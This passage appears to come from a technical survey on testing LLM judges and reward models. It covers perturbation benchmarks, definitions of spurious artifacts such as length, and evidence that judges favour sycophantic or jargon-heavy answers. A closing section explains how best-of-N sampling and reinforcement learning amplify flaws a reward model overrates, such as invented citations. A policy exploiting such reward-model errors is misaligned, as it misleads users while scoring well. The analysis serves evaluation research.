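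In the pairwise test, most of GPT-4 Turbo's misses were ties or verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. Of the 1,884 pairs, it called 410 a tie and changed its verdict in 427. It chose the damaged answer in both orders in only 67 pairs. In 62 of those, the damaged answer had an added assumption, which the judge may have mistaken for thoroughness. If ties and changed verdicts counted as half right, its accuracy would be about 74%. FBI's percentages are therefore not comparable with the accuracy of a reward model, which almost never gives two responses exactly the same score.

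### Harmless edits also change the score

FBI's harmless edits are as important as its errors, because a judge could catch every error by lowering its score after any edit. The table gives the percentage of errors that GPT-4 Turbo missed in each group of prompts, and the last column gives the percentage of harmless edits that affected its verdict.

| Prompt for the judge | Long-form | Factual | Instructions | Reasoning | Harmless edits |
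|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, plain | 57 | 54 | 57 | 25 | 29 |
| Single answer, with a grading rubric | 85 | 73 | 80 | 33 | 4 |
| Pairwise, plain | 77 | 46 | 67 | 35 | 26 |
| Pairwise, naming the quality to assess | 64 | 44 | 59 | 27 | 29 |
| With a reference | 26 | 11 | 49 | 4 | 37 |

Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that simpler prompts work better for scoring single answers, because the judge missed more errors when given a rubric. But with the rubric, the judge also changed its score far less often after harmless edits. On factual questions, the judge with the plain prompt lowered its score for 46% of the errors and changed it for 29% of the harmless edits. With the rubric, the figures were 27% and 4%, which widened the gap from 17 to 23 percentage points. The rubric also widened the gap for instruction following and reasoning, but narrowed it slightly for long-form writing.

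The scale probably explains much of the difference. The rubric prompts allowed only three grades, and a few spelling mistakes may not justify taking away a third of the marks. With five grades, the judge caught slightly more errors.

The rate at which a judge misses errors can be misleading without its results on harmless edits, as Llama 3 70B shows. When given a reference, it missed only 1 to 5% of the errors in each group, the best overall result of any judge. But it also gave less than a perfect score to 87% of the answers with harmless edits, so it was simply grading harshly.

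The judges' explanations were of little help. As in the studies that attached labels to responses, testers learn more from the scores. When GPT-4 Turbo, given the plain single-answer prompt, did not lower its score for an error, its explanation mentioned some mistake in only about 15% of cases.

All the judges in this study are out of date, but the method of pairing errors with harmless edits is still useful.

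### RAND's fixed recipes

FBI is a finished set of answers, so testing a judge on a different task requires new cases. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, released software that makes them. The user supplies a dataset and a judge, and the software applies a fixed set of recipes, mostly by having a language model rewrite responses:

- Label flip: Rewrite a response so that the correct verdict is the opposite.
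- Formatting: Add blank lines, spaces within lines, or indentation.
- Paraphrase: Change the wording but keep the meaning.
- Verbosity: Make the response longer or shorter without changing its content.
- Repeatability: Submit the same response again.
- Ordinal calibration: Write new responses that deserve each grade on the scale.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. On FORTRESS and HarmBench, the judges mostly had to give yes-or-no verdicts on whether a response was harmful. On Persuade, they graded school essays from 1 to 6. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges. A dash means the paper gives no result.

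| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | Persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank lines added | 72.5 | 61.7 | 35.0 |
| Spaces added within lines | 82.5 | 55.0 | 52.5 |
| Lines indented | 80.0 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| Paraphrase | 57.5 | 71.7 | 60.0 |
| Longer version | 65.0 | 76.7 | 42.5 |
| Shorter version | 72.5 | – | 47.5 |
| Same response again | 83.3 | 68.2 | 37.5 |
| Label flip | 50.0 | 63.3 | – |
| New responses for each grade | – | – | 68.0 |

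Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes hurt judges more than wording changes do. But most of the low formatting scores on Persuade can't be due to formatting, because the judges matched the expected grade only 37.5% of the time even when the essay was unchanged.

The harness compares each verdict with an expected label, not with the judge's verdict before the edit. If a judge gives an essay a 3 both before and after someone adds blank lines, the formatting had no effect on the grade, but the judge still fails if the expected grade is 4. On a six-point scale, judges often miss the expected grade by one. To isolate the effect of formatting, a tester would have to compare each judge's grades for the two versions of an essay.

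Blank lines may have had a real effect on the judges' grading. The average error was 1.0 to 1.7 points, depending on the judge, for essays with added blank lines, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 points for unchanged essays. Extra spaces within lines did not increase the error, which was 0.4 to 0.6 points. However, each test used only about ten responses, so a single verdict could change a judge's score by ten percentage points. On FORTRESS, the judges did better after formatting changes than after paraphrases, which contradicts the general conclusion. Dev and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary.

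The 50% on FORTRESS label flips is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. The judges may have missed real changes, or some rewrites may not have reversed the correct verdict. GPT-4o mini wrote the rewrites, and Gemini 3 Pro was supposed to verify them. When Gemini returned safety errors, GPT-4o mini did the verification instead, so some of its rewrites may have had no independent automatic check. People also reviewed the cases and saw no need for changes.

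### Editing the record of an agent's work

The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, contains transcripts of AI agents that received harmful multi-step tasks. Here one language model plans a series of edits to a transcript and another carries them out. Some edits make the agent violate the rubric, and others make it comply. Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4.5 as a judge because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted its score.

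GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each recognized 14 of 16 violations and 15 of 16 compliant transcripts. Opus 4.5 missed more violations, recognizing only 11, and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised more false alarms, accepting only 12 of the compliant transcripts. Differences of three transcripts could easily be due to chance.

Reviewers had to change 14 of the 16 transcripts with violations, mainly because GPT-4o's safety training interfered with writing the violations. They changed only two of the 16 compliant transcripts and nothing in the other three benchmarks. Automatic edits worked well enough for short, simple changes, but long transcripts needed much more correction.

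### One edit, different expected relations

A fixed recipe also assumes that an edit should affect every judge's scores in the same way. RAND's *Reliability Tests*, part of the software's documentation, describes a label flip as a rewrite that contradicts the original but keeps its topic, tone and structure. Contradicting a faithful summary should lower its score from a judge that checks faithfulness to the source, but the score should stay about the same if the judge only assesses fluency.

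*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) makes this its main objection to fixed recipes. Adding relevant detail to a text should lower its score for concision but may raise its score for coverage if the detail was missing before. Formatting may not matter for faithfulness but may matter for professionalism. The table lists three edits to a faithful summary of a news article, with the expected relation for three criteria.

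| Edit | Concision | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an important fact that the summary had left out | Fall | Rise | Stay the same |
| Repeat a sentence | Fall | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| Add a fact that contradicts the article | Fall | Stay the same | Fall |

A recipe consisting only of "make the text longer" covers all three edits, but no single expected relation holds for every judge, or even for every edit given to the same judge. The tester has to read the criterion before deciding which relation to expect.

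### How SANE writes its tests

SANE has a language model do this reading. The model gets the judge's written criterion, the code that runs the judge, some sample texts, and six general requirements that are the same for every judge. For example, monotonicity requires that a text with more of the measured quality not score lower, and dynamic range requires that the judge use enough of its scale.

The model first lists the capabilities the criterion requires. It then writes recipes for each capability. A recipe consists of an edit and an expected relation. Finally, the model applies each recipe to the sample texts. Ludwick and Hsiao call a recipe and its test cases a test family.

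For a judge of toxicity, one capability was to recognize an insult without swear words. The sample text was a neutral summary of a neighborhood sustainability program. SANE added a sentence saying that staff should send the local association material in large print with pictures, since its members functioned at the level of a daycare room. The expected relation was:

score(edited) ≥ score(original) − ε

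Here ε is a small allowance for random variation. The test is lenient, because a judge that missed the insult and gave both texts a toxicity of zero would still pass. Detecting such a judge would require other recipes, such as those for dynamic range.

Ludwick and Hsiao require each case to meet three conditions:

- The recipe and its expected relation fit the judge's criterion (A).
- The edited text carries out the recipe (Z).
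- The expected relation holds for this particular text (I).

Suppose a recipe for testing a concision judge is to repeat a point in a text, which should lower the score. This recipe fits the criterion, but if the added sentence contains new information, the edit doesn't follow the recipe. If the original text already deserves the lowest possible score, the edit is correct, but the expected relation doesn't hold because the score can't fall.

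The probability that a case meets all three conditions is:

P(valid) = P(A) × P(Z given A) × P(I given A and Z)

Multiplying the three rates gives a usable share of about 0.57 for SANE (0.812 × 0.708 × 0.987) and 0.61 for RAND's harness (0.714 × 0.860 × 0.986). SANE's recipes fit the criteria more often, but the edited texts followed the recipes less often. Specific recipes are probably harder to carry out than "add blank lines". Without a check, about four in ten cases from either system would be unusable.

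### Counting recipes and families

Ludwick and Hsiao compared the two systems on judges of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. They had Claude Opus 5 write the cases for both systems, starting from the same 1,200 summaries. They counted a family as validated if at least six of ten sampled cases met all three conditions. They counted a validated family as revealing a fault if the judge violated the expected relation in at least one valid case or in a comparison across the family.

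| | SANE | RAND's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Different recipes that fit a criterion | 108 | 7 |
| Recipes proposed, counted once per judge | 133 | 35 |
| Of these, recipes that fit the judge's criterion | 108 | 25 |
| Validated families | 77 | 21 |
| Families that found a fault | 31 | 10 |
| Validated families if all ten cases must be valid | 22 | 14 |
| Families that found a fault under that rule | 8 | 7 |

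Comparing 108 recipes with seven overstates the difference. RAND's harness applies the same seven recipes to all five judges, and the first row counts each only once, while SANE writes new recipes for each judge. Counting a recipe once per judge gives 108 for SANE and 25 for RAND's harness. The comparison of 77 validated families with 21 already uses this method, so it is the fairer measure of how much more SANE produces.

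Much of SANE's lead depends on accepting families in which up to four of the ten cases are invalid. If all ten must be valid, SANE has 22 families and RAND's harness has 14, and the two methods find almost the same number of faults. The looser rule is defensible because SANE drops the invalid cases before testing, but SANE's recipes are less dependable.

The best argument for specific recipes is that they found faults where general ones didn't. SANE found faults in all five judges, while RAND's harness found none in the judges of professionalism and toxicity. The professionalism judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.34 with human ratings of politeness, the closest human data that Ludwick and Hsiao used. A judge that agrees so weakly with people presumably has some faults, and fixed recipes for layout and paraphrase didn't find them. General recipes can still work well where they apply.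 On coherence, RAND's recipes found faults in three of four validated families, compared with four of 11 for SANE.

### A language model checks the cases

For both systems, three votes from GPT-5.2 decided whether each recipe and case was valid, and no person checked the votes. Ludwick and Hsiao turned off the human review in RAND's harness to compare the two as fully automatic systems. They acknowledge that human checks are needed to estimate how often the votes are wrong.

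A majority of three votes from the same model can be barely more accurate than a single vote, because the model's errors are correlated. If a model is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three votes is right 89.6% of the time. But Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled repeated verdicts from Qwen3 and MiniMax models on LLMBar and found that their errors had correlations of between 0.66 and 0.97. With a correlation of 0.7, their formula gives the 80% model a majority-vote accuracy of 80.5%. For the smallest model they tested, going from one vote to five raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. They didn't test GPT-5.2, so its votes may be more independent.

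Validation errors affect the number of faults more than the number of families, because one violation is enough for a family to count as finding a fault. If 5% of the approved cases were wrong and the errors were independent, a family of ten cases would have a 40% chance of including at least one wrong case, which a judge could fail by giving the correct score.

The third condition also seems to exclude few cases. Once GPT-5.2 had accepted that a text carried out its recipe, it rejected the expected relation in only about 1% of cases for both systems. The relation may almost always hold, or a model that has just approved the edit may tend to approve the relation too. Human verdicts on a sample of cases would settle this.

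### Ranking judges by faithfulness

Ludwick and Hsiao also compared their results with human labels, though indirectly. They used FaithBench, which contains summaries that people have labeled as faithful or unfaithful. They ranked 11 judge models by how well the models' scores separated the two groups on 777 examples, then ranked the same models by how often they passed each system's tests for faithfulness.

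SANE's ranking of 11 models had a rank correlation of 0.852 with the FaithBench ranking, compared with 0.100 for the ranking from RAND's harness. The models included neither Opus 5, which wrote SANE's cases, nor GPT-5.2, which validated them. The higher correlation is good evidence that SANE's faithfulness tests measure something related to faithfulness, even if some of the cases are invalid.

With only 11 models, the correlations are imprecise. A rough calculation gives a 95% range of about 0.5 to 0.96 for SANE and −0.5 to 0.7 for RAND's harness. SANE also had the advantage of more cases, 165 compared with 55. Nearly all the judges had high pass rates on RAND's tests, so a few cases could change their order. Ranking the models on random sets of 55 SANE cases would show how much of the difference comes from the number of cases.

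Faithfulness was also the only criterion they checked this way, because no other had a suitable human-labeled benchmark that both systems could cover. Faithfulness is a favorable case because a summary either agrees with its source or doesn't. The result may not hold for professionalism, whose meaning people disagree about more.

### Reward models have no written criterion

All of these checks depend on the first condition, that the recipe fits the criterion. A tester can find an LLM judge's criterion in its prompt, but a reward model trained on overall preference has no written criterion. It learned from labelers' choices, which combine accuracy, completeness, tone and length in unrecorded proportions.

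The labelers' guidelines are a partial substitute. They may require answers to be complete and concise without specifying how to weigh one against the other. If an edit adds a useful fact and 50 words, the guidelines don't determine whether the overall score should rise or fall.

This matters because the different qualities don't usually go together. Sai and colleagues compared human ratings on separate criteria for six text-generation tasks and found correlations below 0.5 for most pairs of criteria, and often below 0.3. Translation was an exception, because earlier work had found a correlation of 0.69 between fluency and adequacy (how much of the meaning the translation keeps). A single overall score therefore makes more sense for translation than for most of the other tasks.

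Some edits, such as FBI's wrong calculations, are still safe to use on a reward model because they make a response worse on one quality without improving it on another. If the reward model scores the response with the wrong calculation higher, the tester can call that an error without knowing how the labelers weighed accuracy against length. If an edit instead adds a fact that makes the response more complete but less concise, the tester needs to know which version the labelers would have chosen.

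## When a feature should change the score

Adding a useful fact to a response usually makes it longer, so a reward model that then gives it a higher score may be rewarding the fact or the extra length. To tell which, a tester needs a definition of "artifact" that works for features, such as length, that people sometimes have good reason to care about. NLP researchers proposed several definitions in 2021 and 2022, mostly for text classifiers, and these lead to different conclusions about length.

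### No single feature should predict the label

The strictest definition comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature of the input, such as the presence of a word, carries any information about the label. With two equally common labels, this means:

P(label | feature) = 0.5 for every feature

Any simple feature that predicts the label is then an artifact, including the word "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews containing the word are positive, but a competent reader knows that it can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is useful to someone who only wants to classify reviews accurately, but they object to treating a system's use of it as evidence that the system understands language.

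They look for artifacts with a standard statistical test:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of examples with the feature, p̂ is the share of them with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the feature carried no information. In a test for length in preference data, n is the number of pairs, p̂ is the share in which labelers chose the longer response, and p₀ is 0.5. If the chosen response is longer in 60 of 100 pairs, z = 0.1/0.05 = 2. Chance alone would produce a z at least that large about 2% of the time. If the chosen response is longer in 6,000 of 10,000 pairs, z = 0.1/0.005 = 20, and chance is not a plausible explanation.

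Labelers chose the longer response 60% of the time in both cases, so z measures how sure we can be that an association exists, not how strong it is. With 10,000 pairs, a share of 51% also gives a z of 2. With 80,000 pairs, the size of the Skywork preference dataset, 50.4% is enough. A large dataset will fail this test on almost any feature. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI and used a strict threshold because of that number, but they still found that even "for" and "to" predict the neutral label and "there" and "near" predict entailment.

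Such weak associations can still affect a model. The researchers gave single words to a classifier trained on SNLI and compared the 50 words with the highest z for each label with the 50 lowest. The classifier's average probability for the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-z words. They acknowledge that a single word is an unnatural input, so the effect in whole sentences may differ.

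Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. Gardner and colleagues model a biased collector as someone who throws out a fraction r of the examples in which a feature appears with the "wrong" label. Of the remaining examples with the feature, a share of 1/(2 − r) then has the expected label. Suppose labelers choose longer and shorter responses equally often, but a developer's filter discards a third of the pairs that the shorter one won. The longer response then wins 1/(2 − 1/3) = 60% of the remaining pairs, however many there are.

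The same 60% could arise without a filter. Someone who asks how to repot a plant may choose the longer answer because it mentions drainage. Length counts as an artifact in both cases because the definition depends only on how often each label occurs. A developer who removed the association would also remove part of what people wanted.

### Changing only the feature

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from edits instead of counts. Let Z be something that should not affect a prediction, such as the cuisine in a restaurant review. X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and nothing else were different. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if, for any two values z and z′:

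f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

CheckList's invariance tests check that a prediction stays the same after particular edits, such as changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food". A predictor that gives every text the same score would also pass, so sensitivity tests are needed too. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes sensitivity tests as using the smallest edits that should change the true label.

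Under this definition, length may predict the label, as long as the score stays the same when *only* the length changes. But as with RM-Bench's summaries, changing the length almost always changes the content or wording too, so a change in score doesn't prove a bias towards length.

Veitch and colleagues describe a similar problem with product reviews. Suppose a reviewer's enthusiasm shouldn't affect a prediction of how helpful readers will find the review. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful. To be invariant to enthusiasm, a predictor has to ignore the extra detail, even if it is useful in every setting. Similarly, a reward model that had to be invariant to whether the policy aimed for 100 words or 300 would have to ignore any facts that the policy added to reach 300.

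Developers seldom have a perfect edit of every text, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what an invariant predictor's scores must look like on ordinary data. This depends on the causal direction. If readers vote on a finished review, the text causes the label. If a reviewer settles on a star rating and then writes a text to explain it, the label causes the text. Applied to length, the conditions are:

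- If the text causes the label, long and short responses should have the same distribution of scores overall. This assumes that the link between length and label doesn't come from how someone selected the examples.
- If the label causes the text, long and short responses should have the same distribution of scores among responses with the same label.

In preference data, the text causes the label when a labeler reads two finished responses and picks one, but the label causes the text when a language model is instructed to write a bad response, as in RM-Bench's chat domain.

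Choosing the wrong condition can penalize a sound reward model. Suppose a language model writes 100 good responses, 80 of them long, and 100 bad ones, 20 of them long. A reward model gives every good response 1 and every bad one 0. Length does not affect the score among responses of the same quality, so the reward model meets the condition for data in which the label causes the text. But its average score is 0.8 for long responses and 0.2 for short ones, so it fails the other condition, and a developer who enforced that condition would make it worse.

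Veitch and colleagues found such an effect when they trained BERT to predict a product's category from its reviews, a task in which the label causes the text. Enforcing the wrong condition made the model *more* sensitive to swaps between positive and negative adjectives, which shouldn't affect the category. On MultiNLI, where crowd workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label, enforcing the right condition greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation, while enforcing the wrong one didn't improve it.

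A predictor can meet the right condition without being invariant. Veitch and colleagues also acknowledge that their method discards too much information when Z shares a cause with parts of the text that matter. Length is likely to be such a case, because a careful writer may produce responses that are both longer and more accurate.

### Features that satisfy only one definition

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows that a feature can predict the label without affecting it, and vice versa. Suppose a collection of restaurant reviews has 40 positive and 10 negative reviews of pizza, and 10 positive and 40 negative reviews of sushi. The dish predicts the label, since 80% of the pizza reviews are positive. But "The pizza was delicious" is still positive if we change "pizza" to "sushi".

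Negation can have the opposite pattern. Suppose half the positive reviews say "was great" and half say "wasn't disappointing", while half the negative ones say "was disappointing" and half say "wasn't great". "Wasn't" and both adjectives appear equally often with each label, so no single word predicts the label. Yet swapping "was" and "wasn't" reverses the meaning of any of these reviews.

Length can follow the same pattern as negation. Suppose labelers compare responses to 100 prompts that ask for a quick fact and 100 that ask for a detailed explanation.

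| Prompts | Longer response chosen | z |
|---|---|---|
| Quick fact | 20 of 100 | −6 |
| Detailed explanation | 80 of 100 | 6 |
| All | 100 of 200 | 0 |

Length doesn't predict the labels across the whole dataset, so it isn't an artifact by Gardner and colleagues' definition. But these labelers clearly cared about length, and a reward model that didn't use it would often fail to match their labels.

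Eisenstein recommends that developers focus on features like the dish, which predict the label even though changing them would not change it. An association between pizza and praise can easily reverse in another town, while "delicious" will mean much the same there. Finding such features requires knowledge of the task, because the counts alone don't show why a feature predicts the label. For length, the developer would have to know why labelers chose the longer responses. According to *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022), neither definition works for features that partly determine the correct label, and such features are common in language tasks. Length is one of them whenever people choose a longer response because of what it adds.

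### Balancing the dataset

A developer could try to avoid deciding when length should change the score by balancing the data so that the longer response wins exactly half the time. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing can easily do too little or too much.

They illustrate the first problem with a sentiment dataset of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the dataset is balanced for single words. But a classifier could memorize the four two-word phrases without learning what "not" does. It would then label "not very good" positive, because that phrase contains "very good". A reward model trained on length-balanced data could likewise learn to favor long responses with headings and short ones without them.

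Balancing pairs of features too would remove the patterns a model should learn from these datasets. In the four-phrase dataset, it would mean adding a negative "very good", a positive "very bad" and so on, which would leave nothing to learn. In the table of 200 prompts, length is already balanced overall, so the next step would be to balance it within each type of prompt. That would erase the labelers' preference for short answers to quick questions and detailed answers to requests for detail.

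Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that developers should want a fully balanced dataset even if they could build one. People leave much context unstated and rely on others to assume the usual case. Someone who asks who the president of the United States is normally means the current one, unless the conversation is about 2019 or *The West Wing*. Similarly, someone who asks how vaccines work rarely specifies a length but probably expects more than one sentence. A reward model needs such defaults, even though they will sometimes be wrong.

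Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that balancing still removes some artifacts. One of their alternatives is to give each example more context. For length, this could mean writing prompts that state how much detail the user wants.

### Asking people about the edited pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, don't assume that an edit should leave the score unchanged. They ask people which version they prefer and measure how far reward models and LLM judges depart from those choices. They study five features:

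- Length: more words.
- Structure: lists instead of ordinary paragraphs.
- Jargon: technical vocabulary that the answer doesn't need.
- Sycophancy: agreement with the user's opinion.
- Vagueness: many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

They used 100 prompts for each feature. The prompts for length, structure and jargon were real questions to chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. Most of the prompts for vagueness were questions about NLP research.

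GPT-4o answered each prompt and rewrote its answer to strengthen the feature. It then rewrote the result again to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original answer, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both versions. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers calculated two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature

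miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model disagrees with the human majority

A model can match people's skew and still be badly miscalibrated. If a model and the human majority each prefer the longer version in 40 of 100 pairs, their skew is the same. But if the two sets of 40 don't overlap, the model and the majority disagree on 80 pairs, so miscalibration is 80%.

The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork data, and three LLM judges. On average, the models preferred the version with more of the feature in over 60% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs.

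The results for structure and jargon show why the human judgments matter. The reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, which an invariance test would count as their worst bias. But people liked structure about as much, and miscalibration was only 12.6%, the lowest of the five. With jargon, the reward models seemed almost neutral, choosing it in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in only 20.9%. Miscalibration was above 50%. Unrelated choices made at these rates would disagree about 49% of the time, so the reward models' choices seem to have been nearly unrelated to people's.

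For length, the reward models' skew was 60.1% and people's was 33.7%. The LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also preferred the more sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. A response was chosen 65.5% of the time when it was the only one in its pair structured as a list, and 54.4% of the time when it was the only one containing jargon. Both features predict the label, but the edited pairs suggest different reasons. People preferred structure even when little else changed, but they mostly rejected added jargon. Jargon may predict the label in the training data because experts use it, much as pizza predicted praise in Eisenstein's example. The comparison between the edited pairs and the Skywork data is loose because their prompts and labelers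 differ.

### How far to trust the human majority

People hardly agreed about length. Bharadwaj and colleagues dropped ties and fully split votes, then counted a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%. The average for length was 71.9%, so only about 16% of the pairs had a unanimous vote. Random voting would give an average between 71 and 75%, depending on how often people chose "tie". The majority's choice on any one length pair is therefore mostly noise, and even an ideal reward model would often disagree with it. People's overall preference for the shorter version is more reliable, because they preferred the longer one in only 33.7% of about 90 pairs, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

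The edits also change more than length. GPT-4o was instructed to "make it longer, but change *nothing* else", which isn't possible. In the paper's example, the original sentence lists three benefits of exercise. The longer version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day, mentions cortisol and uses more technical language. Comparing models with people on this pair is still fair, since both judge the same text. But the result doesn't show that length itself raised the reward models' scores.

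The method also assumes that the majority's preference is the right standard. This is doubtful for sycophancy, because a reward model that matched people would favor the flattering version about half the time. A developer who wants honest answers needs a standard other than what users like. Three of the researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions required expertise, and they knew the study's purpose.

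Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models by having GPT-4o add a feature to the rejected response in existing preference pairs and training the models further on the modified pairs. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench. Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, for which miscalibration fell by about 23 and 17 points. For length, skew fell by 15.2 points but miscalibration fell by only 3.4, and the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11.0. For structure, miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

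The rise for structure isn't surprising, because the added feature was always in the rejected response. Such pairs train a reward model to penalize the feature whether or not people dislike it. Gardner and colleagues had analyzed this risk for edited classification data. Under strong simplifying assumptions, they calculated that edits remove artifacts only if, for each feature, they change the label about half the time. They found that in BoolQ's existing contrast set, the edits changed the label a little less than half the time for a typical word, and almost no word artifacts remained. In IMDb's, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many artifacts as the originals. A developer correcting a length bias would similarly need some pairs in which the longer response wins.

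### Several correct answers

The Ties category of RewardBench 2 doesn't need a human vote on each pair, because every prompt has a known set of correct answers. Malik and colleagues combine two checks into one score. The first is whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and the second is whether the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers.

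Suppose three reward models score answers to "Name a color of the rainbow":

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Green | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Violet | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Brown (incorrect) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

We measure the gap between correct and incorrect answers as the difference in score between "violet" and "brown". Model A passes both checks because this gap is 1.5 and the scores of the correct answers differ by only 0.5. Model B passes the first check because it ranks "brown" last, but it fails the second because the gap is 0.5 and the scores of the correct answers differ by 3.5. Model C fails the first check because it ranks "violet" below "brown".

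An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't detect Model B's fault. But in reinforcement learning, Model B would reward a policy more for switching from "violet" to "red" than for switching from "brown" to "violet". Malik and colleagues want the incentive to answer correctly to be stronger than any incentive to give the same correct answer every time.

The second check can also be used to set a limit on how much a score may vary between equally good answers. The limit is based on the reward model's own scores, so multiplying them all by ten would not affect the result.

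The table shows scores for some of the models in the 2025 paper.

| Reward model or judge | Ties | Average over all six categories |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, a judge | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, a judge | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 75.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a judge | 67.2 | 75.4 |

The model with the best average was well behind the leader on Ties. A judge that rates each answer separately may have an advantage over a reward model on the second check, since it can easily give every correct answer the same rating. The combined score doesn't show which check a model failed, so an 81 could mean that the model ranked wrong answers too high or that it scored one correct answer arbitrarily higher than the others.

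Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models on different preference data. Their best models trained from Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4 on Ties with one dataset, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both. Combining the same datasets helped an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model much less. It scored 56.1 and 57.5 with the datasets separately and 60.6 with both. They don't explain the difference. Ties has only 102 prompts, so a gap of a few points means little.

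Ties requires a list of the correct answers and also assumes that users have no reason to prefer one correct answer to another. That assumption is reasonable for colors of the rainbow but not for explanations of how vaccines work, because two explanations may both be correct while one is clearer.

A tester could adapt the format to test length by writing each answer in two ways, such as "Red" and "One of the colors of the rainbow is red". Some users may slightly prefer the full sentence, so the two scores needn't be equal. But if a reward model scores "One of the colors of the rainbow is brown" above "Red", it is giving length or phrasing more weight than correctness.

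## What test scores say about the trained policy

Most classifiers, such as those that rate the sentiment of film reviews, receive inputs that weren't written to exploit their errors (spam filters are an exception), so their error rate on a random test set is a fair guide to their error rate in use. But a reward model's inputs come from a policy, and both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning favor whatever the reward model overrates.

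### A flaw in one response in a hundred

Suppose 1% of a policy's responses contain an invented citation, and the reward model always scores these above responses without one. In a test set of random pairs, about 2% of pairs would have exactly one response with an invented citation. If the reward model had no other fault, its accuracy on the test set would be about 98%.

In best-of-64 sampling, the user gets a flawed response whenever at least one of the 64 samples has the flaw. The probability of that is:

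1 − 0.99^64 ≈ 0.47

A flaw that a random test set would meet once in a hundred responses therefore reaches the user on about 47% of prompts.

This calculation assumes that the samples are independent and that each has a 1% chance of containing the flaw, whatever the prompt. If the flaw instead occurred in 10% of responses to a tenth of the prompts and nowhere else, the overall rate would still be 1%, but best-of-64 would return a flawed response on only about 10% of prompts. The calculation also assumes that responses with the flaw always outscore those without it. If the flaw added only a little to the score, best-of-64 would often select a much better response without it.

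Reinforcement learning can go further, because it changes how often the policy produces the flaw. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a standard result for the policy that best balances a high score against the penalty for drifting from the original model:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(score/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 1% of responses are flawed before training, flawed responses score 1, all others score 0, and β is 0.2. Training multiplies the weight of flawed responses by e^5 ≈ 148, which raises their share to 1.48/(1.48 + 0.99) ≈ 60%. With β at 0.1, their share rises above 99%. Real training only approximates this optimum.

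Doubling all of a reward model's scores has the same effect as halving β. The model's benchmark accuracy would stay the same, but in this example the share of flawed responses would rise from 60% to over 99%.

### RewardBench 2 and best-of-16

A benchmark for choosing reward models should predict how well the resulting policy does. Malik and colleagues checked this for best-of-N sampling with 113 reward models. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven test sets, covering math, code, factual questions and following instructions. Each reward model selected the responses it scored highest, and the average quality of those responses had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's RewardBench 2 score. The Factuality category predicted quality best. The Ties category predicted it less well, perhaps because none of the seven test sets requires a reward model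 to treat correct answers equally.

The high correlation is partly due to the experiment's design. The 113 reward models ranged from very bad to very good, which makes any benchmark look more predictive than it would be for choosing among the best ones. The researchers also deliberately chose a fairly weak policy, because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice of reward model mattered less. A flaw that occurs in 1% of responses appears in only about 15% of samples of 16, so the experiment provides little evidence about heavier selection.

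### RewardBench 2 and reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine test sets. The table gives the range of results for each group of reward models.

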